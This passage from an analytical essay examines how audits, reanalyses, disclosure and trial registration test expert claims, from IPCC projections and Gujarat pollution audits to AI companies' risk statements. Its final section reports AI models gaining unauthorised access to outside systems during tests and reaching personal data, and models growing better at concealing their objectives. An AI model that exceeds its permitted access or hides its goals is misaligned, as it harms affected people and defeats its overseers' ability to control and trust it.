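Sea level is a harder test because it depends on ice as well as heat. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's 1996 assessment with three decades of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the panel's most likely projection was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9.

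The 1996 projection of sea level rise was less accurate than the small error in its total suggests. The total was only about 1 centimetre too low, but the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. It must therefore have overestimated other contributions, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers, by a centimetre or more. These errors partly cancelled out by luck, which may not last, because ice sheets could contribute far more in the coming decades than they have so far.

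The repeated underestimates of ice loss fit the theory of least drama, but lack of knowledge is a simpler explanation. In the 1990s scientists knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, so reticence is not needed to explain their low estimates. Lack of knowledge was a weaker explanation by 2007, when satellite measurements had already shown the ice moving faster than the models could reproduce.

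### The Himalayan glaciers and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most embarrassing error was an exaggeration. In one chapter of the 2007 volume on the effects of warming, IPCC scientists wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The scientists had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers queried the passage, but the scientists left it in. Governments never debated it because it was not in the summary for policymakers.

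Glaciologists exposed the mistake, and the panel admitted it in January 2010. Two months earlier, someone had published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics read them as evidence that the scientists had tried to keep opposing views out of the literature. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the two events led the panel to change its procedures.

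The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body that national science academies had founded, to review how the panel worked. Its committee reported in August 2010. It thought that the assessments had been successful overall but recommended that the panel:

- give review editors the authority to make sure that authors deal with serious objections;
- enforce stricter rules for sources that no journal has reviewed;
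- give numerical probabilities only where there is enough evidence, since some authors had expressed high confidence in vague or poorly supported statements;
- adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, which it did not have;
- appoint an executive director and a small executive committee with some members from outside the panel, and limit its leaders to one assessment each.

The panel accepted much of this. The IPCC (2011) amended its procedures at a meeting in Kampala that November. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and a rule against using newspapers and magazines as sources. It created an executive committee, but filled it with its own office-holders. Hai describes the two scales that authors now use. When they can quantify a finding, they give its likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Otherwise they give their confidence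 in it, from "very low" to "very high".

Most of these rules guard against claims with too little support. Leaving accelerating ice flow out of the 2007 projection would have broken none of them. Critics had attacked the panel for a false alarm, and the reforms made another one less likely. Brysse and colleagues would expect roughly this response from a cautious institution.

### A worst case becomes "business as usual"

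The overstatement with the widest effect was probably the description of a scenario called RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing new. Many researchers and journalists described it this way. RCP8.5 is the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways, which many modellers used from about 2011 as assumptions about future emissions. In it, human activity adds 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100, more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Hausfather and colleagues call it a high-emissions extreme.

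It made sense to run models with RCP8.5 because a large change in forcing makes the effects of warming easier to tell apart from natural variation. Pielke argues that this is why its successor, SSP5-8.5, stayed in the set of scenarios, and that nobody had to act dishonestly for the result to mislead. Modellers picked a convenient scenario, other researchers used the available model runs, IPCC authors assessed the resulting papers, and journalists reported the most striking numbers. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, blames the IPCC more directly. *Science evolved, the narrative didn’t* argues that the panel stopped treating scenarios as alternative futures and began in effect to treat them as predictions.

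RCP8.5 looked less extreme at first than it does now. Brysse and colleagues noted that emissions before the 2008 financial crisis had followed the highest scenarios of an earlier set, and counted this as evidence that scientists had been too cautious. Growth in emissions later slowed. In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* against calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather had just defended the record of climate models, so he had no wish to discredit them.

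According to Public, an outlet hostile to the panel, a paper published in April 2026 by ScenarioMIP, the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate models, treated RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as no longer plausible. Pielke announced that RCP8.5 was "officially dead". The campaign group Media Matters collected the reaction in conservative media in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Commentators on Fox News and the editors of *National Review* used the revision to attack climate policy as a whole, though the editors conceded that the paper's explanation could be read as a justification of current climate policy. If policy and cheaper clean energy made the scenario less likely, the people who warned about it were not simply wrong. But a study of damage under RCP8.5 describes an extreme case, and readers who took it for the expected one overestimated the risk.

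### The retracted estimate of economic damage

In April 2024 *Nature* published a paper in which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated that climate change would cost the world economy $38 trillion a year by mid-century. News organisations reported the figure widely, and a network of central banks used the work in its scenarios for testing banks.

Other economists reanalysed the data and found that excluding Uzbekistan, whose economic figures for 1995 to 1999 were faulty, reduced the projected loss of income by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues were also criticised for treating neighbouring regions as independent evidence, which made their estimates look more certain than they were. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Pielke (2026) reports in *You Can't Trust 'Climate Economics'* that Kotz and colleagues accepted that the errors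 were "too substantial" for a correction.

Pielke sees the retraction as a sign of a deeper problem and questions whether anyone can measure the effect of climate on the economy from historical records. His doubt is reasonable for this kind of research but does not extend to the temperature projections, which rest on physics and have been scored for accuracy. The error also does not show that the authors were trying to alarm anyone, since bad data can push an estimate either way. However, a result that fits people's expectations may attract less suspicion, and the paper passed peer review with the faulty figures.

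The paper appeared after the Sixth Assessment was complete, so no IPCC assessment had relied on it. In a revised analysis, the estimated loss of income by 2050 was 17%, compared with 19% in the original, and the uncertainty range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The central estimate for 2050 changed little, so the original paper had mainly overstated the certainty of its projection for that year.

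## Which audits have been tested and what they changed

Economists found the errors in the $38 trillion estimate only after news organisations and central banks had used it. Other checks happen earlier. A regulator can change who pays an auditor, a journal can require authors to declare their interests, and researchers can publish their plans before they see any results. People usually defend these checks as common sense, and only a few have been tested in a controlled way. The best test was of pollution audits in India.

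### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of what they released into the air and water. Auditors needed a certificate from the state's pollution regulator, which could withdraw it for false reporting, and they could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

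Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities, they moved 233 to a new system at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
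- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would satisfy the rules without looking suspiciously good.

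| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so recruiting more honest auditors can't explain the change.

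About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. On one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where someone was likely to act on them. The GAO's audits of nanotechnology budgets were also independent, but agencies kept overcounting by about the same share.

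The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of breaking the rules.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Duflo and colleagues argued that each depended on the others. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor whom plants still chose would profit from a reputation for leniency. They had some evidence that the bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year. But they did not introduce the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time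 may have caused the jump.

The old system was also so poor that many reforms might have improved on it. Auditors who charge enough to cover the work and have a valuable reputation to protect may be more accurate even when their clients pay them, though Duflo and colleagues doubted that reputation alone was enough.

Before the reform, the regulator could not tell a heavily polluting plant from one just within the limit, because both submitted similar numbers. Afterwards it usually could, but cheating was still possible. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off later. Back-check staff might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Under either system, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in any given year, and some of the dirtiest plants may have been among them.

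Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. J-PAL reports that emissions fell 28% during the experiment, but gives no results for the statewide scheme.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But they also list audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, and leave the fees to later guidelines. Depending on how officials interpret them, the rules could bring back the conflict of interest that the experiment removed. Auditors must keep information about a project confidential, so a factory's neighbours may learn little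 from an honest audit. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

Italy introduced random assignment on a much larger scale, for the auditors who check and advise on town budgets. Mayors chose these auditors until a 2011 reform, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended. Because terms ended on different dates, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

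Vannutelli measured budgets, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so this is indirect evidence that the auditors became more truthful. It fits the experience in Gujarat, and the effects were larger in towns that had shown signs of a cosy relationship with their auditors before the reform. In December 2019, large cities got round the new system by persuading the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

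### Reworking the original data

Random assignment suits routine measurements that many auditors could make. It is less useful for a large study that took two decades and that nobody can quickly repeat. The practical way to check such a study is for an independent team to reanalyze the original data.

In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that the adult death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26% higher than in the least polluted, after they adjusted for smoking and other differences. They had followed 8,111 people for 14 to 16 years. A 1995 study of 552,138 people, using American Cancer Society data, put the difference between the most and least polluted cities at 17%. The EPA relied partly on these two studies in 1997 when it set limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

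The EPA's pollution limits could be expensive, and industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so instead of publishing the records, Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis. The institute gets half its money from the EPA, which wanted to defend its limits, and half from makers of vehicles and engines, whose products emit the pollution.

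According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), the institute appointed an expert panel to choose the reanalysis team and excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies. The panel advertised for a team, received 13 applications, and checked them for conflicts of interest, such as research meant to support one side in the dispute over the limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or involvement in writing the EPA's own review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team presented its plan for public comment, and a separate panel later reviewed the results. The original researchers supplied data and explanations but did none of the reanalysis.

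The team first checked a sample of the records and found only a few errors, none of which made much difference. It then repeated the original calculations and got almost the same increases in the death rate, 28% instead of 26% for the six cities and 18% instead of 17% for the larger study. Finally, it tried methods that the original researchers had not used.

Some of these weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. In the six cities, the link shrank substantially, though it remained statistically significant, when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study. In the larger study, neighbouring cities tended to have similar pollution and death rates, but the original method had treated them as unrelated. Correcting for this reduced the estimates, as did adding another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. Krewski's team concluded that the deaths might be due to more than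 one component of city air. But some of the measured sulphate had formed by accident during sampling, and removing it slightly raised the estimated risk from sulphate in the larger study.

Outsiders still couldn't see the health records, but they no longer had to take Harvard's word for the results. The reanalysis showed that the original researchers had not miscalculated or depended on one convenient model, and it showed which assumptions mattered most. It could not make up for weaknesses in the data, such as the small number of cities. The institute's reviewers pointed out that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths.

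Many critics remained unpersuaded. Arnett (2010) still dismissed the increases of 26% and 17% as weak in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation. An unmeasured difference between cities could more easily explain a small increase than a large one, but even a small increase means many deaths when most of the population breathes the pollution.

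Another critic, in the Fox News column *The EPA's Secret Science*, cited the reanalysis itself, complaining that data on exercise had cut the estimated risk by almost 30%. The Health Effects Institute, however, said that adding physical activity to the model had not materially changed the findings. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a 30% cut would reduce an 18% increase in deaths to about 13%, a sizeable drop that still leaves an increase.

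Critics raised new statistical objections after the reanalysis. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012), which extended the six-city study to 2009, lists several, including that the studies had few observations at pollution levels as low as the legal limits. Critics also kept complaining about secrecy, because the health records stayed confidential. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the six-city study faced aggressive scrutiny from Congress and the EPA over its "secret" data. Harvard researchers have since revisited the findings and reaffirmed them.

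Officials can also leave a finding out of a decision without refuting it. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the economic value of better health when setting air pollution limits.

The Health Effects Institute has shown that it will publish corrections to its own work. In 2002, investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in the statistical model behind most studies of how daily changes in pollution affect deaths, including a large study that the institute had paid for. The institute published a revised analysis of that study, along with reanalyses of other studies that the EPA had selected. Publishing the correction went against the institute's interest, because it lost some prestige by doing so.

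### When a critic does the reanalysis

A reanalysis can be more convincing when the people doing it expect a different answer. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised climate scientists and doubted the accuracy of the global temperature record. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth set up a project to reanalyse it, now called Berkeley Earth, because they "found merit in some of the concerns of climate skeptics". The Register (2011) reported that Bill Gates gave the project $100,000 and that a foundation of the Koch family, whose wealth comes largely from fossil fuels, gave $150,000.

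Sceptics had accused earlier teams of choosing convenient weather stations and adjusting the readings to create a warming trend. They also argued that many stations were badly placed, or had warmed only because cities had grown around them. Muller's team combined more than a billion readings from 15 sources, tested each complaint, and found that none made much difference to the trend. Inside Climate News' *New Analysis of Global Temperature Record Confirms the World Is Warming* reported the team's finding that the land had warmed by around 1°C since the mid-1950s, in agreement with the official American and British records.

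The agreement showed outsiders that the earlier teams' choices had not produced the warming. The official records alone could not have shown this, however closely they matched each other, because their compilers might have shared the same habits. Muller said the team's biggest surprise was how closely the results matched, according to Mongabay's *Independent climate study comes to same conclusion as world's climatologists* (2011).

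Muller also changed his own mind. In a 2012 *New York Times* article quoted by Common Dreams (2012), he called himself "a converted skeptic" and said he now thought that people had caused almost all of the warming. The evidence for this cause was weaker than the evidence for the warming itself, since a temperature record can show that the world has warmed without showing why. In *BEST Results Consistent with Human-Caused Global Warming*, a post on a website that rebuts climate sceptics, dana1981 (2012) welcomed his conclusion about the cause but noted that the paper had not yet passed peer review.

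Muller had hoped to win over people who were "properly skeptical". Many sceptics had expected him to prove them right, according to Mother Jones' *Skeptics’ Last, BEST Hope?* (2011). The best-known test of their openness was the response of Anthony Watts, a blogger who had long criticised the placing of weather stations. Watts had promised to accept whatever the project found, but he then objected to its methods and to the release of the results before peer review. People who already accepted the official records were delighted.

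Muller's conversion is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks. News reports made it more dramatic by presenting him as a committed opponent. Common Dreams wrote that he had founded the project to debunk fears of global warming, whereas The Register reported that its stated goal was neither to prove nor to disprove the temperature rise. Changing sides brought him a lot of attention, so the announcement was partly in his interest. But the temperature record doesn't depend on his motives, because other teams using different methods had reached the same result.

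Interested parties can abuse reanalysis, as the beryllium industry's consultants did with the lung cancer data. A company can also delay a rule by demanding data for years. The Health Effects Institute guarded against a slanted analysis by having outsiders choose the team and by publishing the plan early, but it could not stop opponents from demanding another reanalysis.

### Declaring an interest

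Both reanalyses were expensive, but disclosing a conflict of interest costs almost nothing. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. It is supposed to help people allow for an adviser's stake.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing advisers' incentives. Volunteers estimated how much money a jar held after seeing it briefly from a distance, with advice from others who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In the second case, the researchers varied whether the estimators knew about the incentive.

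Advisers whose stake was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose stake was secret. Estimators who knew about the stake lowered the advisers' figures, but not by enough. Disclosure helps only if estimators subtract more than it leads advisers to add. In an invented example, a jar holds $16 and an adviser with a secret stake says it holds $20. The estimator believes this and is $4 out. If the adviser has to reveal the stake and says $24 instead, an estimator who subtracts $2 will guess $22 and be $6 out.

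Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may raise their figures because they expect listeners to discount them. They may also feel that, having given fair warning, they are morally free to push their own interest. Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) supported both reasons. They also found that showing listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side helped those who discounted too little. Other experiments have found that disclosure can make people trust an adviser less yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing might look like an accusation.

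Some experimenters have found that disclosure works better when advisers get feedback, face penalties or work in a profession with strong norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker reviewed this evidence and doubted that it applies to real life. They argued that disclosure does best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. A doctor with ties to a drug company usually believes in the drug, and the patient may too. The objection is reasonable, but Cain was defending a conclusion he had built his career on. The original experiments were also unrealistic, because the participants were students who would never meet again and so had no reputation to lose.

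Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also used coin jars, but its advisers had to worry about their reputations. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and might be unnecessary where advisers competed for clients. Few scientists who report on the risks of a new chemical compete for clients in this way, and the public may not learn for decades whether they were right.

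These experiments concern people who hear one adviser at a time. Disclosure warns someone reading a single article of possible bias, but the reader has to guess how far to discount it. Researchers who compare hundreds of articles can use disclosure much more effectively because they can estimate the size of the bias. They couldn't have measured the funding effect if journals had not printed sponsors' names.

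Authors can defeat the purpose of disclosure by declaring nothing, as many who wrote on passive smoking did, or by declaring so many minor ties that readers miss the important one. Readers also cannot tell from a general statement that an author "has received fees from industry" whether the payer would gain or lose by the conclusion.

### Fixing the main outcome in advance

Even with disclosure, researchers can measure many outcomes and emphasize the one that suits them. Registration is meant to prevent this by having them enter the study in a public register and name the main outcome they will use to judge it. A 1997 US law led to the register ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Many leading journals soon refused to publish unregistered trials.

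Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

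Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. If researchers could still have presented any of these as the main result, 12 to 14 of the later trials (48% to 56%) might have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the earlier rate. About a quarter of the earlier articles had not specified a main outcome.

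Kaplan and Irvin said they could not show that registration caused the change. Because every trial after 2000 had registered and none before it had, any other change at about that time could produce the same pattern. They considered whether new drugs had faced tougher comparisons, but trials used a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%). Company involvement was common in the later trials and would normally push results towards success. They accepted that improvements in ordinary medical care, which make it harder for a new treatment to add anything, might explain part of the fall. The funding institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials but few of the earlier ones, and it may have run them more strictly.

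The trials had also started to measure different things. Many early ones judged a treatment by its effect on blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Sorting the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list by their main outcome gives roughly this picture:

| Main outcome | Found a benefit, before 2000 | Found a benefit, 2000 onwards |
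|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| A measurement, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The later trials concentrated on harder outcomes, but this accounts for little of the fall in the success rate. If each kind of outcome had kept its pre-2000 success rate, about 13 of the 25 later trials would have found a benefit.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding in the 1990s, before the register opened, so they may have been registered before publication but not before they started. If registration kept the researchers honest, it did so by committing them to a main outcome partway through, when they might already have had some idea of the results. Their original plans may have fixed the main outcome anyway, in which case the register only made the plan public.

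Unsuccessful trials can also become more common without a new rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covered 35 fertility trials from years when registration was already normal. It put the share without a significant result at 60% for 2010 to 2015 and 75% for 2021 to 2025, while the trials grew much larger. The first period contains only five trials, so this is a weak hint that something other than a new rule may be raising the share.

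A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that a treatment is useless. A 2017 study, *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?*, looked at 92 heart trials without a significant result. In 41 of them, the data were compatible with a 25% reduction in risk. This was more common in small trials (71%) than in larger ones (28%).

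Registration lets outsiders compare the outcome researchers promised with the one they published, but only if the entry is precise and someone checks. Researchers can register after seeing the results, describe the outcome vaguely enough to allow several versions, or never publish the trial. Kaplan and Irvin found no main publication for 10 of the 84 trials they searched for.

Disclosure helped readers of these trials less. After 2000, 28% of the articles still had no section on authors' interests. Every article with such a section listed at least one author who had consulted for industry, so readers could not use these sections to judge which trials deserved more trust.

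Registration may help less with studies of harm than with studies of benefit. A company testing whether its drug works wants a significant result, and registration makes it harder to get one by searching the data. A company testing whether its chemical is dangerous usually wants no significant result. Registration can stop the company from dropping a measurement that shows harm, but the company can still get a reassuring answer by registering and running a study that is too small or too short to detect harm. To prevent that, someone with no stake in the answer would have to judge the design before the study began.

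## AI companies: reasons to raise the alarm and reasons to reassure

AI companies test the safety of their own products, choose which results to publish and write the summaries that most people read, as makers of drugs and chemicals have done. But some AI company leaders also warn that the technology could kill everyone, and outsiders have to decide whether such a warning goes against the company's interest or advertises its product.

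On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. US companies that do this must publish a prospectus listing the "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Anthropic's list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### What alarm and reassurance are worth

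A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may pay more for a technology that could overturn the economy than for a better search engine. Warning about risks can also help a company hire, because researchers who worry about AI may prefer managers who share that worry. It can attract customers too. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) noted that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising safety, and that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways its main selling point.

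Rules that follow an alarm may suit large companies. If a law required safety audits that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

Reassurance protects sales, since a bank won't give its records to a model that might leak them. It also avoids written admissions of risk, which can end up in court as Exxon's memos did. Caution takes time, and AI companies have little time to spare. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz didn't consider good growth (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has committed $750 billion to computing, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand.

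Whether a company has more reason to raise the alarm or to reassure probably depends on the danger. Warning that future AI might escape human control makes the product seem powerful and admits no fault that a customer could sue over. Admitting that today's chatbot gives bad medical advice makes the product look worse and could invite lawsuits. Companies are therefore likely to talk more freely about distant catastrophes than about the ordinary harm their products already do.

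### The charge that fear is marketing

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, described several reasons people have to raise the alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, and that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors. He said others gained attention, a chance to present themselves as saviours, or customers for a business that helps developers comply with new rules. Ng also described how people praised for a mild warning tend to make stronger ones, and then feel bound to stay consistent. That is closer to mission bias than to marketing, because everyone involved may be sincere. He added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he preferred to argue about policies.

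In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on social media of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026, in a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, he said that the company "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In September 2026 he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off new calls for AI rules (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

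The third critic, Yann LeCun, won the Turing Award for his work on AI and used to lead research at Meta. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). A few weeks earlier LeCun had called Amodei "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The two accusations are hard to reconcile, since a deluded man believes his own warnings. Both could be true only if Amodei has persuaded himself of something that happens to suit him.

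The critics have interests too. LeCun chairs his own AI company, AMI Labs, Sacks invests in technology companies, and Ng says he strongly favours open-source AI. All three would prefer lighter rules on it.

Amodei replied to Sacks in a public statement in October 2025. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California safety law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its customers. In answer to LeCun's charge, Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open models. There is a further reply in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company told investors that rules of the kind it supports "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth, and that regulators had used its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". Lansing (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic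 Wants To Set The Rules*.

Companies' conduct is better evidence than any of these statements. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put revenue at risk, though it concerned how customers use AI, not how dangerous AI is. The same month, Anthropic weakened a promise that could have cost it more: its 2023 safety policy had committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the new version replaced the pause with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against.

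In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and its main rival OpenAI to show their sincerity by slowing down without asking for anything in return, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Refusing to slow down alone is weaker evidence of insincerity than Sacks implies. A company that merely wanted favourable rules would insist that everyone slow down together, but so would one that sincerely feared the technology and expected a less careful rival to overtake it.

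Marketing probably helps explain why the warnings are so prominent, but it's a poor explanation of where they came from. LeCun himself dates Amodei's warnings to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, about two years before Anthropic existed.

### Statements that carry different penalties

AI companies make claims about risk in product announcements, when lobbying legislators, and in system cards, which are safety reports on particular models. A false claim has more serious consequences in some of these settings than in others.

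| Kind of statement | What a misleading one can cost | Where the incentives point |
|---|---|---|
| Product announcement | Bad reviews; action by consumer regulators | More about ability, less about faults |
| System card | Embarrassment if outsiders repeat the tests; in California, a fine for false statements about catastrophic risk | Many faults disclosed, but an acceptable overall rating |
| Lobbying position | Very little, because legislators can seldom check a forecast | Emphasis on dangers that the proposed law would cover |
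| Risk factors in a prospectus | Lawsuits from investors over a falsehood or an important omission | Every danger listed, few probabilities |

California's SB 53 introduced fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Lawsuits are a bigger threat, but investors sue companies for leaving out a danger and hardly ever for including a remote one. That helps explain why risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in Meta's. The length therefore shows little about what Anthropic's managers believe. The mention of catastrophe also shows little, because Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and investors could have complained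 if the company had then said nothing about it.

Specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. The company also wrote that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Such statements could put off customers, and if they were false, staff or the owners of the affected systems could contradict them.

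Anthropic's prospectus describes existential risk more mildly than some of its staff do elsewhere. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI behave as intended, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reports that he put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. The sentence in the prospectus reads "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and gives no probability. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is grave, complained that Anthropic was playing it down to sound like a normal company.

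Anthropic softened the warnings in the document it wrote to sell shares, which needs explaining if they are purely a sales pitch. One possible explanation is that vague dread attracts investors but a figure of 10% would frighten them. Lawyers would also dislike a number that nobody can defend, and Hubinger was speaking for himself.

Some statements that seem to contradict each other are about different things. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in February. That rating covered the models the company had at the time, while Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is about AI that doesn't exist yet.

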